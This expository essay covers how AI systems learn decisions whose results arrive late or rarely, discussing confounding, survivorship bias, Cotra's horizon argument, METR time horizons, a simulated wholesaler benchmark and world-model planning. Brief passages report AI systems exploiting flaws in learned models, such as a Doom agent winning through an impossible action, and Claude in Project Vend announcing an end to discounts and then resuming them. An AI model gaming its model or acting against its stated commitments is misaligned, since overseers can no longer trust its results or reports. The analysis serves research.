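*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes a similar problem with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a program that isn't given the dates may calculate that higher prices attract more passengers. The holidays are a confounder, a hidden cause of both changes. Economists sometimes address this by finding something that affects the price but not the demand, such as the cost of fuel. Price changes caused by fuel costs then show how passengers respond to price. This method needs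 many sales at different fuel costs, and a government would struggle to find anything comparable for its decisions to go to war.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates what only the expert knew from disturbances that even the expert didn't notice. A learner can sometimes recover part of the expert's knowledge from earlier events in the same case. For example, if a health minister ordered extra hospital beds the day before, she had probably seen a worrying report. The learner must also avoid mistaking the unnoticed disturbances for the expert's reasons, and it needs enough cases to tell them apart.

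### Copying the winners

Failed companies stop publishing accounts and failed leaders lose their posts, so the available records tend to over-represent successes, which is known as survivorship bias. Suppose that 1,000 firms, each worth 100, split evenly between a cautious strategy and a risky one. The cautious strategy has a 95% chance of raising a firm's value to 110, and the risky one has a 30% chance of raising it to 200. Firms whose strategy fails are worth nothing.

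| Strategy | Firms | Survivors | Value of each survivor | Average value, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 500 | 475 | 110 | 104.5 |
| Risky | 500 | 150 | 200 | 60 |

The 150 most valuable firms all took the risk, so a program that copies the top 100 will learn to take it every time. It will lose 40% of a firm's value on average, while the cautious strategy would gain 4.5%. Copying every survivor would do less harm, since 76% of them were cautious. But a program that compared the survivors' results would still choose the risky strategy, because the survivors that took the risk averaged 200 and the cautious ones averaged 110.

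Businesses study successful competitors without also examining failed ones. Jerker Denrell, who researches how organisations learn, asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had examined failures as well as successes. They said they hadn't, because they were interested in success (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* describes an experiment in which people bet on whether graduates or dropouts were more likely to succeed as company founders. Of those shown examples of successful graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those shown successful dropouts.

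Machine learning researchers have met the same problem in programs that learn which actions preceded a good result and then repeat them. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates it with Connect Four, a game in which players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The learner can always win by playing well to the end, or it can stack four pieces on the right and win sooner if the opponent doesn't block them. Stacking on the right looks like an excellent strategy in the records of quick wins, because those records leave out the games in which the opponent blocked it.

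A complete archive would remove survivorship bias, but if it were short, it would still be hard to tell skill from luck. Suppose that one minister in ten makes decisions that succeed 70% of the time, and that the others succeed 50% of the time. After one success, the chance that a minister belongs to the better group rises only from 10% to 13%. After five successes in a row, it is still only 37%, and most ministers will face fewer than five epidemics.

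The most successful people may not be the most skilled on average. *A normative theory of luck* discusses a model by Denrell and Liu in which early success makes later success more likely, as when a product's popularity attracts more customers. Extreme success then tends to occur where early luck is amplified most, and there luck can outweigh skill. Denrell concludes that persistently high performance can be a sign of inferior ability. This seems to apply less to separate epidemics than to companies, though a general who wins one battle by luck may well get the best troops for the next.

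Some programs estimate how skilled each expert is before copying them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested one such method on demonstrators whose skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators scored between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to about 0.1 on most tasks, as large as the skill being measured. The method tended to overestimate weak demonstrators, though a later stage of training corrected most of the resulting mistakes. People responding to a new disease may all be weak demonstrators, and a program that only compares them with each other could easily miss this.

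### Can a copy surpass its teachers?

A program that copies many people can sometimes do better than any of them, although researchers don't generally expect an imitator to outperform its expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, treats that expectation as a common confusion. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. The models saw written lists of moves and were never told the rules. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

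They did this only at a low "temperature", a setting that determines how a model turns its predictions into moves. If the model predicts that 60% of players would move the queen, then at a temperature of 1 it moves the queen 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that copies its players perfectly and plays this way can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always chooses the most popular move, which is like taking a majority vote. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

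A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If 101 advisers each choose correctly between two options 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But suppose they all learned the same mistaken doctrine, which makes every one of them wrong in 20% of cases. Each is right 75% of the time in the other cases, and so still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is then right in only 80% of cases, and adding more advisers won't help, because they all make the same mistake in the other 20%.

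Generals who attended the same academy, or ministers who relied on the same epidemic model, are likely to share errors of this kind. The chess experiment also suggests that variety matters. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, perhaps because stronger players' moves vary less and their remaining errors are more alike. Zhang and colleagues had about a billion games to draw on. They say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

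A program can also surpass the experts it copies if the records include results, because it can give more weight to choices that worked. This method, called offline reinforcement learning, uses rewards but learns from a fixed set of records. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) applied it to past battles in competitive Pokémon, a strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponent has. One version played 613 battles against people and reached a rating that implies about an 80% chance of beating a typical opponent. Its rating fell over the next 100 games, after the researchers stopped avoiding a competition in which top players used new accounts. As in Diplomacy, the program could learn from many human games played under fixed rules. With few records, it would mostly give more weight to choices that worked by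 luck.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used invented facts to study what a model can learn from a group of experts. When 100 simulated experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. If the experts share misconceptions, a model can still do well if they write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on a subject then comes from people who are right about it.

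Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that can be answered only by combining facts from two different experts. They argue that a model may learn to combine the facts if this is simpler than memorising every answer. This could help with a decision that nobody has faced before. An epidemiologist may know how much a school closure slows an infection, and an economist may know the economic cost of a lost year of school, so a model that had learned from both might weigh one against the other. But the model can combine only what somebody already knows, and perhaps nobody knows how long parents will comply with the closure.

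## Carrying skill over from tasks with quick feedback

Records of expert decisions help only where experts have already faced something similar. Transfer doesn't require such records, because the learner builds skill on other tasks that give quick feedback. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that AI companies train mostly on short tasks, which are cheap to run and easy to grade. If Paul Christiano is right that long-term planning is mostly short-term thinking about a long-term question, this training should also make AI systems better at planning for an epidemic.

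### The cost of judging an attempt

A less hopeful view is the horizon-length hypothesis, that training a system requires more computation the longer it takes to find out whether an attempt was any good. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, expressed this as a formula while estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She defined a task's effective horizon length as the amount of experience a system needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. This length is about a second for predicting the next word of a text and might be years for managing a company.

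Her formula for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

F × H × K × Pᵅ

Here F is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. K × Pᵅ is the number of attempts the system needs. Cotra's worked example sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8.

Her example is a system that can learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person, and she assumes that each attempt takes an hour of play to judge. A system with 3 billion parameters would need about 65 billion attempts, or 7.4 million years of play. At 10¹¹ operations per second, that is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which she prices at roughly $200 million. If each attempt took a year to judge, the same formula would put the cost at nearly $2 trillion.

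Cotra considered effective horizons from one second to several years plausible for an AI system that could transform the economy, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate rose from 10³¹ operations with horizons of around half a minute to 10³⁸ with horizons of around a year. She took the long horizons seriously mainly because such a system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals over generations that lasted months or years, so developers might need equally long trials to tell which of two systems learns better.

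According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra's report underestimated how fast the effective computing power available for AI would grow. Long trials may therefore be more feasible than she expected, but that growth isn't evidence of how long the trials have to be.

More computing power also can't remove the wait for results. Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts at a task whose result takes a year, which is very few by the standards of Cotra's formula. Ten thousand copies could make those attempts in a single year if each had a company to run, but they would all be following the policy they started with. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in rounds, and each round needs the results of the one before, so ten rounds of 1,000 attempts would take at least ten years. The copies in each round would also run their companies in the same year, so if there was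 no recession that year, none of them would learn how to manage a company through one.

A simulator could compress the ten years into days. Cotra expected that training with very long horizons would have to run much faster than real time, with only a tiny share of the experience coming from human interaction. But relying on a simulator brings back the problem of building an accurate one from few real outcomes.

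### How much of a long task needs long practice

Cotra also listed reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter than the task. Some skills that take a long time to judge may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. She imagines a robot with many joints that earns its reward only by walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is complicated, but each movement gives quick feedback. Learning which way to walk is simple, but the feedback takes 10,000 steps. If the robot needs N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is

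(N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)

The average is about 2 steps with one long example for every 10,000 short ones, and about 100 steps with one for every 100.

OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 may have benefited from something similar. Cotra says that a typical game took about 20 minutes, while the program trained with a horizon of only about two minutes. Its very strong fast-paced combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. Brilliant execution might also rescue a mediocre war plan, but skill in running vaccination clinics would not help a government that had ordered the wrong vaccine.

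Another of Cotra's models describes how far skills that can be judged quickly carry over to slower ones. A fraction q of the training goes on skills that take one second to judge, the same fraction of what remains goes on skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2. Cotra was very uncertain about this kind of question, and she thought disagreement about it explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

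She also points out that a system may only need to act at the beginning, and its developers can then wait to see what happens. This saves computation because the system doesn't have to run while they wait, but the results don't arrive any sooner.

Experiments have since tested parts of the hypothesis. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) varied the horizon in a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits. The number of examples the system needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If, for illustration, the fixed amount were 10,000 and every step added 10, a 10-step task would need 10,100 examples and a 1,000-step task 20,000. A horizon 100 times longer would only about double the number of examples needed. But at long enough horizons, the proportional part would make up most of the total, as Cotra's formula assumes.

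Results from larger systems are less reassuring. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested offline reinforcement learning with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of recorded data. Many existing algorithms still levelled off well below the best possible performance, which the paper attributes mainly to long horizons.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* gave language models tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning, but took different numbers of actions. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, because the models had trouble finding successful sequences and working out which actions had led to success. Training on shortened versions was more stable, and the resulting models also did better on longer versions. This is good evidence for transfer from short tasks to long ones when the long task contains nothing new. Transfer is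 harder when the long version requires different skills, as in Richard Ngo's example of reducing crime over ten minutes or ten years.

### When more time makes a task easier

In *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, the essayist Gwern questions whether longer tasks are harder. A chess grandmaster with only a few seconds per move may lose a game they would win with hours to think. Language models often solve more problems when they write out their reasoning, although this takes many more steps than answering directly. Extra time lets a player or model break a problem into parts and correct mistakes.

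Barak and Edelman's calculation, in which the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, assumes that any single mistake causes failure. In Gwern's example of hiring, mistakes can be corrected. If a chief executive picks a suitable candidate only 60% of the time but can recognise and replace an unsuitable one, the chance of finding someone suitable within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A company that lasts long enough to make three attempts can therefore do well with mediocre judgement about each candidate.

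Gwern also thinks the amount of available data may matter more than the length of the task. An AI system might manage a company by email before it could fetch a visitor's coffee, because people have written so much about executives' decisions and almost nothing about the movements needed to carry a cup. Tom Reed would reply that most of the writing about executives is commentary.

These examples suggest that a task's length alone is a poor measure of its difficulty. Gwern doesn't expect playing 1,000 games of noughts and crosses in a row to be much harder to learn than playing one, even with a single score at the end. A government managing an epidemic has some of the same opportunities for correction, because it can tighten or relax its rules every week, but it can't reverse the deaths that have already occurred.

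Longer tasks also leave more time for something unusual to happen. An event with a 1% chance each month has about a 70% chance of happening at least once in ten years. A system that practised on month-long tasks would see it in only one task in a hundred, and might learn to ignore it.

### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses over a hundred software tasks and measures the length of each by how long a human expert takes. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time.

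These horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, at 16 hours or more.

In its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, and the second by less than 4. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months, which multiplies it by about 8 in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts recent growth at roughly tenfold a year. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement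 learning takes up a sizable part of AI companies' spending on computation, because they will then have less room to expand reinforcement learning.

The measurements have become less reliable as the systems have improved. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results depend more on the method of analysis as fewer tasks remain that the systems can't do. Fixing one modelling mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

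For high-stakes decisions, a 50% success rate is also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, but its 80% horizon was only about fifteen minutes. Its odds of success therefore rose from even to 4 to 1 when the task was a quarter as long. If the odds kept rising in inverse proportion to task length, it would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 36 seconds. By the same calculation, a system with a 16-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and newer systems may lose reliability more slowly as tasks get longer.

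The AI Futures Project thinks that growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete could accelerate, because people complete long projects by combining many smaller skills with general ones such as planning and learning. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, built Facebook in stages, with skills such as programming, raising money and hiring. A system that had learned to combine skills this way might need few new ones to go from a year-long project to a much longer one. The group admits that nobody knows what all these skills are or what length of task would show that a system had mastered them.

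METR's results show that systems can carry out long sequences of work without detailed supervision. But its time horizon measures how much work a task takes, while the difficulty with rare decisions is how long the result takes to arrive. A programmer who has worked for 16 hours can run the program and see whether it works, whereas a cabinet can decide in an afternoon to close schools and still be waiting for some of the results decades later. Even a system that could complete a year's work on its own might have learned entirely from tasks that somebody could grade as soon as they were finished.

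### Ninety days in a simulated business

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), of the San Francisco company Oro AI, tested the missing ability more directly in their preprint *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. Their benchmark, SMB Bench, simulates a fruit and vegetable wholesaler over a 90-day quarter, with an AI model as the buyer. The model starts a new conversation each morning, with only a notebook and the company's records to remind it of earlier days. It compares suppliers' offers, orders stock, and decides which customers to protect from shortages with emergency local purchases, which cost about two and a half times the wholesale price.

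Many mistakes in running the wholesaler have delayed effects. If the shelves are empty, the sales records don't show how much shoppers would have bought. In some quarters, restaurants and caterers that receive too little also reduce their later orders. After three weeks of receiving 10% less than they ordered, they cut their business with the wholesaler by two-thirds. Emergency purchases prevent this but use up the cash needed for future stock.

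The benchmark uses six businesses, each under three conditions. Customers don't react to shortages in normal quarters, but they do in customer-loss quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The conditions look identical to the buyer on the first morning. Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 combinations three times, which gave 859 valid runs.

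Bansal and colleagues compared the models with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the past two weeks and orders enough to cover deliveries with a small margin. Only three models earned more than this rule on average. In the table, "changed quarters" means the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters combined.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
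| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

Eight of the sixteen models lost money overall. A more elaborate script that imitates an experienced wholesaler earned $10,795, and a program that knew the future earned $16,923, so there was plenty of room to do better. Results under normal conditions can be misleading. DeepSeek was only about $2,300 behind the fixed rule in normal quarters, but about $13,000 behind when its mistakes had delayed costs.

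The models often recognised a problem without solving it. Bansal and colleagues found 136 numerical forecasts of demand in the notes of nine models. In 107 of these cases, the model stocked less than 60% of what it had forecast. GPT-6 Astra noted that it had run out of broccoli on seven consecutive days, then ran out on nine of the next ten. When the researchers replayed some quarters and placed the additional orders that the models had called for in their notes, the final value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

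The nine models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortages. In 69 of these (21.4%), a model wrote that customers were ordering less because it had failed to deliver enough. It also protected all six restaurant and catering accounts within three days in only 12 of those 69 quarters, or 3.7% of the total. Some of the other quarters were not failures, because a model that had protected every customer from the beginning had little to diagnose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was already protecting about 94% of its customers' product orders by day 14 of the customer-loss quarters.

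Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 of one quarter and didn't start protecting its customers until day 71. Grok 4.7 decided to leave its customers unprotected until it saw evidence that shortages reduced their orders. That policy would be reasonable if the evidence came in time, but most of the orders were gone by the end of that quarter.

One run of Gemini 4 Argon did much better. On the second day it protected two of the six customers. By the tenth day, the four unprotected customers had halved their orders while the other two had not, and it protected everyone that morning. Perhaps by accident, it had created a comparison group, which gave it clear evidence after eight days. A government could do something similar by introducing a measure in some regions first, if the infection spread slowly enough and people accepted the unequal treatment.

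These businesses all simulate the same trade, and Bansal and colleagues wrote the rules for how customers and suppliers behave. They also selected situations in which a buyer that ignored delayed effects would have measurable losses, so these effects are probably more prominent in the benchmark than in an average quarter. The models' notes don't fully explain their decisions.

Earlier tests found similar weaknesses. Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. An employee questioned the staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff.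 The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The shop did better in a second phase later that year, after Anthropic introduced newer models and made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

### Training on the parts and on the whole

To measure whether practice on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones, researchers need some way to check the second kind. With the simulated wholesaler, they can reward a model for decisions they can score the same day, then run the simulation to the end of the quarter and see whether profit has improved.

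Bansal and colleagues first trained a model on one part of the job, reordering onions, and scored each morning's decision separately. The scores rose reliably, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the skill didn't transfer to other businesses. Suppliers charged extra for small deliveries, so the right onion order depended on what else was in the delivery. Onions bought one morning could spoil later, and the money spent on them was no longer available for emergency purchases. Early versions trained on single decisions ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

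This is a problem for the idea that long-term skill consists of short-term parts. The parts may well exist, but a score for one can be wrong if it leaves out the effects on the others. A health ministry that judged its epidemic response by the number of hospital beds free each morning could make this mistake. It might cancel so many operations to free beds that it caused more deaths than it prevented.

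Imitation did not work either. The researchers trained a model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs of leading models. It became much better at predicting those actions, but 17 of its 24 attempts to continue a quarter from day 60 ended in technical errors, and none of the 24 earned more than the run it started from. The training data included the leading models' actions but not their private reasoning, which may explain the failure.

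Their more successful method let an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, practice making decisions and see their full consequences. They restored a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run and had the model continue from there four times, each time to the end of the quarter. The model received a reward whenever it finished with more profit than the original run. Training took four rounds of 16 continuations, only 64 in total. A real company could wait a month or less for each of four rounds, but it could not return to the same morning to try again.

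The model practiced on four businesses, and the researchers used a fifth to choose its instructions. They then tested the trained model once on a sixth business that was new to it, and compared it with an untrained copy with the same instructions. Each version played 12 quarters.

The trained model cancelled its customers' protection about once a quarter, compared with nearly six times for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one of its 12 quarters, compared with three for the untrained model. But it was no better at recognising when empty shelves had hidden demand, which both models did about 85% of the time. Training mainly made the model act more consistently on something it could already recognise.

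It is uncertain whether this made it a better buyer. It lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, while the untrained version lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from about $730 worse than the untrained version to about $3,710 better. If the true difference is $1,489 and results vary as much as they did here, researchers would need about 55 quarters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A real business would need nearly 14 years to test each version that long.

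People also did part of the learning. The researchers studied records from the four practice businesses and added two rules to both versions' instructions: protect every customer from the first day, and avoid holding more stock than the business can sell before it has to cut the price. On the fifth business, changes to the instructions accounted for about $9,800 of an $11,000 improvement, although part of this came from preventing technical failures. The researchers didn't test the original instructions on the sixth business, so nobody knows how much the rules helped there.

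The rule about limiting stock may even have done harm. On the sixth business, the trained model held less than a day's stock on average, while deliveries took about 1.3 days. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190. Nearly 90% of the trained model's emergency spending occurred when cheaper wholesale offers had been available.

A skill that had seemed to transfer also failed because of a small difference between the two businesses. When the cheapest supplier became unreliable on the fifth business, the trained model moved many of its orders to another that could deliver the next day. On the sixth business, the reliable alternatives took two days. The model wrote in its notes that the failing supplier was cancelling 15–20% of orders, but that supplier's share of its purchases rose from 67% to 75%.

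## Planning with a learned model of how the world responds

If a supplier were unreliable, a planner managing the simulated wholesaler would use each alternative's delivery time to predict how much stock each possible order would leave on the shelves every morning, then place the order with the best predicted result. It would not need a fixed habit for such cases, but it would need to know how the world responds to actions. A learner can acquire some of that knowledge from very different decisions.

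### Predicting, comparing and acting

In a survey of the field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a probability distribution:

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is the action. The model gives probabilities for the next state sₜ₊₁, the observation oₜ₊₁ that the system will make in it, and the reward rₜ. The state is often partly hidden, so the system has to infer it from its observations and actions so far. A health ministry, for example, sees test results and hospital admissions but never the true number of infections.

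The system first learns to predict the results of actions from records of past situations, the actions taken and what followed. When it faces a decision, it considers several actions and predicts where each would lead, using each predicted situation as the starting point for the next prediction. It scores the predicted results, takes the best action or just its first step, and observes what happens. It then trains the model on any difference between the prediction and the observation, and repeats the process. For example, a ministry could compare the predicted effects of closing schools now, in two weeks or not at all, then correct its model a week later if infections had fallen by less than predicted.

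DeepMind's MuZero (2020) is a well-known early success. AlphaZero had used the rules of chess to look ahead, but MuZero learned its own model, which predicted only the quantities it needed for planning. Zidan and colleagues credit it with superhuman performance in several difficult domains. The Dreamer programs, including DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 (2025), use a model mainly to train a policy on imagined sequences of events, so they don't have to compare many futures each time they act. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learns first from large amounts of unlabelled data, and researchers can then use it to plan a robot's movements. This fits Yann LeCun's argument that a driver can learn from safe observation why not to steer off a cliff.

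Later work in robotics uses learned models more directly. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes LUMOS, which trains skills inside a learned model and transfers them to a real robot without further tuning, and VLAW, which alternates between improving the policy and improving the model.

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) built a robot system that plans at the moment of decision. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposes a goal such as moving the gripper to a mug. A video model then predicts what the cameras would show if the robot made that move. If the predicted video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, the vision-language model raises the target. The system then tests a grid of neighbouring positions in the video model, ranks the predicted results and carries out the move with the best one.

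The video model receives pictures of the robot's future pose, so it only has to predict how everything else will respond. The system did better than leading imitation policies when the researchers moved objects or combined tasks. Those policies tended to reach for where an object had been in their demonstrations.

A planner can't make up for a bad world model by searching more candidate actions. Zhang and colleagues divide the loss from a single planning step into several parts. One part comes from the spacing between the candidate actions and shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions they vary in. In three dimensions, the planner needs eight times as many candidates to halve this part. The world model's error is a separate part that doesn't depend on N.

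### When planning needs less data than copying

*World Action Planner* also compares how much data planners and imitators need. Its theorem assumes C tasks with the same S states, A actions, H steps and rules for how actions change the state. The tasks differ only in their rewards. Each learner gets K episodes in total. The imitator sees what experts did in each task, while the planner chooses its own actions and learns how the world responds.

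The planner's shortfall from the best possible result shrinks in proportion to 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there is some set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least of the order of

min(H, HSC/K)

Only the imitator's formula includes the number of tasks, C. An observed change in the world improves the planner's predictions for every task. The imitator learns from an expert's action only what to do in the task the expert was doing, so with K demonstrations it has only about K/C for each task.

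But the planner's error falls more slowly as data accumulates. It needs four times as many episodes to halve its error, while the imitator's formula allows it to halve the error with twice as many. The planner therefore has the advantage only if C is greater than roughly

H⁴SA/ε

where ε is the shortfall one is willing to accept. Take a tiny world with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, in which each step can earn up to 1 point and a shortfall of 1 point is acceptable. Ignoring constant factors, the threshold is 800,000 tasks. The imitator needs at least about 200 demonstrations for each task, and the planner's guarantee requires about 160 million episodes however many tasks there are. These are worst-case figures, and real planners may need far less data. With only a few tasks and a large number of states, though, the theorem gives no reason to prefer planning, and copying may need less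 data.

The planner must also score the results of tasks it has never done. The theorem assumes that it knows each task's reward, and in the robot system the vision-language model judges whether the final picture shows success. Zhang and colleagues say that a planner that had to learn each reward separately would face the same penalty as the imitator. Telling whether a mug is on a shelf is fairly easy. A government would find it harder to score an epidemic response that saved 2,000 lives but made every pupil miss three months of school, because people would disagree about the score even if they agreed on the prediction.

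The planner in the theorem also explores freely. In a second theorem, for worlds that a fixed set of features can describe, the shortfall is proportional to 1/(κ√K), where κ measures how well some exploration policy could cover all those features. If κ halves, the planner needs four times as many episodes (K) to reach the same shortfall. In an epidemic, some features can't be explored at all, such as the effect of letting hospitals overflow, so κ is close to zero.

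The second theorem gives a stronger argument for planning. In its example, the best action switches 2A times as the task gradually changes, where A is the number of actions, so ten actions give 20 switches. Some simple types of policy cannot represent that many switches, no matter how many demonstrations they learn from. The planner doesn't need to represent them, because it learns a fairly short description of the world and works out the best action when it needs one.

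### How well language models predict the next step

Language models could supply some general knowledge of how the world responds. *From Word to World* favoured this idea in an experiment with artificial training data, and also measured how accurately models predicted responses. The researchers had GPT-4o act in several text environments, and trained smaller models to predict the environment's exact response to each action. They collected 40,000 sequences of actions in ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks, and 70,000 in the shopping environment WebShop.

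After this training, a version of Qwen2.5-7B predicted 99.9% of the responses in ALFWorld and 79% of those in WebShop. Without it, the best general-purpose model in the comparison predicted 77% in ALFWorld, even with three examples. General knowledge helped, but near-perfect prediction required tens of thousands of records from the environment.

Predicting single steps accurately doesn't guarantee that a whole plan will work. The researchers had agents complete tasks inside the learned model, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. This consistency ratio averaged 96% in ALFWorld, but only 67% in WebShop with the Qwen model and 76% with the Llama-based one.

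Most of WebShop's difficulty came from its search results. When the predictions started from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The model seems to have predicted the rest of the shopping process well enough, but it couldn't predict what a search would return. Similarly, a ministry may benefit more from an accurate count of current infections than from a better theory of how they spread.

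The model was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one it had learned from. In a science environment, consistency for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, was only 49% when the model had learned from 4,000 of GPT-4o's attempts, but 81% when the 4,000 attempts came from four different agents. Records of several ways of acting, including poor ones, helped the model predict the results of an unfamiliar agent's actions.

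*From Word to World* also tested using the learned model as a check before an irreversible decision. A purchase in WebShop ends the task, so the agents first used the model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell back to 26%.

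The paper's explanation is that repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour and takes it away from situations covered by the model's training. A simpler cause may also contribute, which is that an agent that keeps proposing purchases until the model approves one gives the model more chances to approve a bad one. If the model wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases, it has a 65% chance of approving at least one out of ten.

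### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

Suppose a planner can choose between two actions. It has used the first many times, so its model correctly estimates that action's value at 60. The second is worth 50, but the planner has little data about it, so the model's estimate is equally likely to be 70 or 30. If the estimate is 30, the planner takes the first action and gets 60. If the estimate is 70, it takes the second and gets 50 instead of the predicted 70.

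The model is right about the second action on average, but the planner chooses that action only when the estimate is too high. On average it expects 65 and gets 55, when it would have got 60 by ignoring the second action. With ten such uncertain actions and independent errors, at least one estimate will be too high in all but 1 case in 1,024, so the planner will nearly always expect 70 and get 50. A more thorough search for good actions therefore finds more of the model's mistakes.

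*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which an agent learned to play a version of the shooting game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. The agent scored well in the model by putting out incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real order is the reverse. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large set of policies. It also derives a "safe horizon", within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation. This gives some support for planning only a short way ahead and then measuring again, though such short plans may leave out the consequences that matter most in a war or a merger.

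One family of remedies makes the planner pessimistic. It can train several models on the same records and subtract a penalty from the planner's estimates where the models' predictions disagree. In the example with two actions, a penalty of 20 reduces the second action's estimate from 70 to 50, and the planner correctly stays with the first. But if the second action were worth 70, the planner would still reject it and lose 10 points every time. The robots that practised only actions close to their demonstrations were similarly cautious. The models may also agree on a wrong prediction because they all learned from records with the same gap.

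*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes looking for the mistakes before the planner does. It argues that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single step that a planner learns to repeat. It therefore sets up a contest between the simulator and an opposing policy:

min over M̂ of [max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|]

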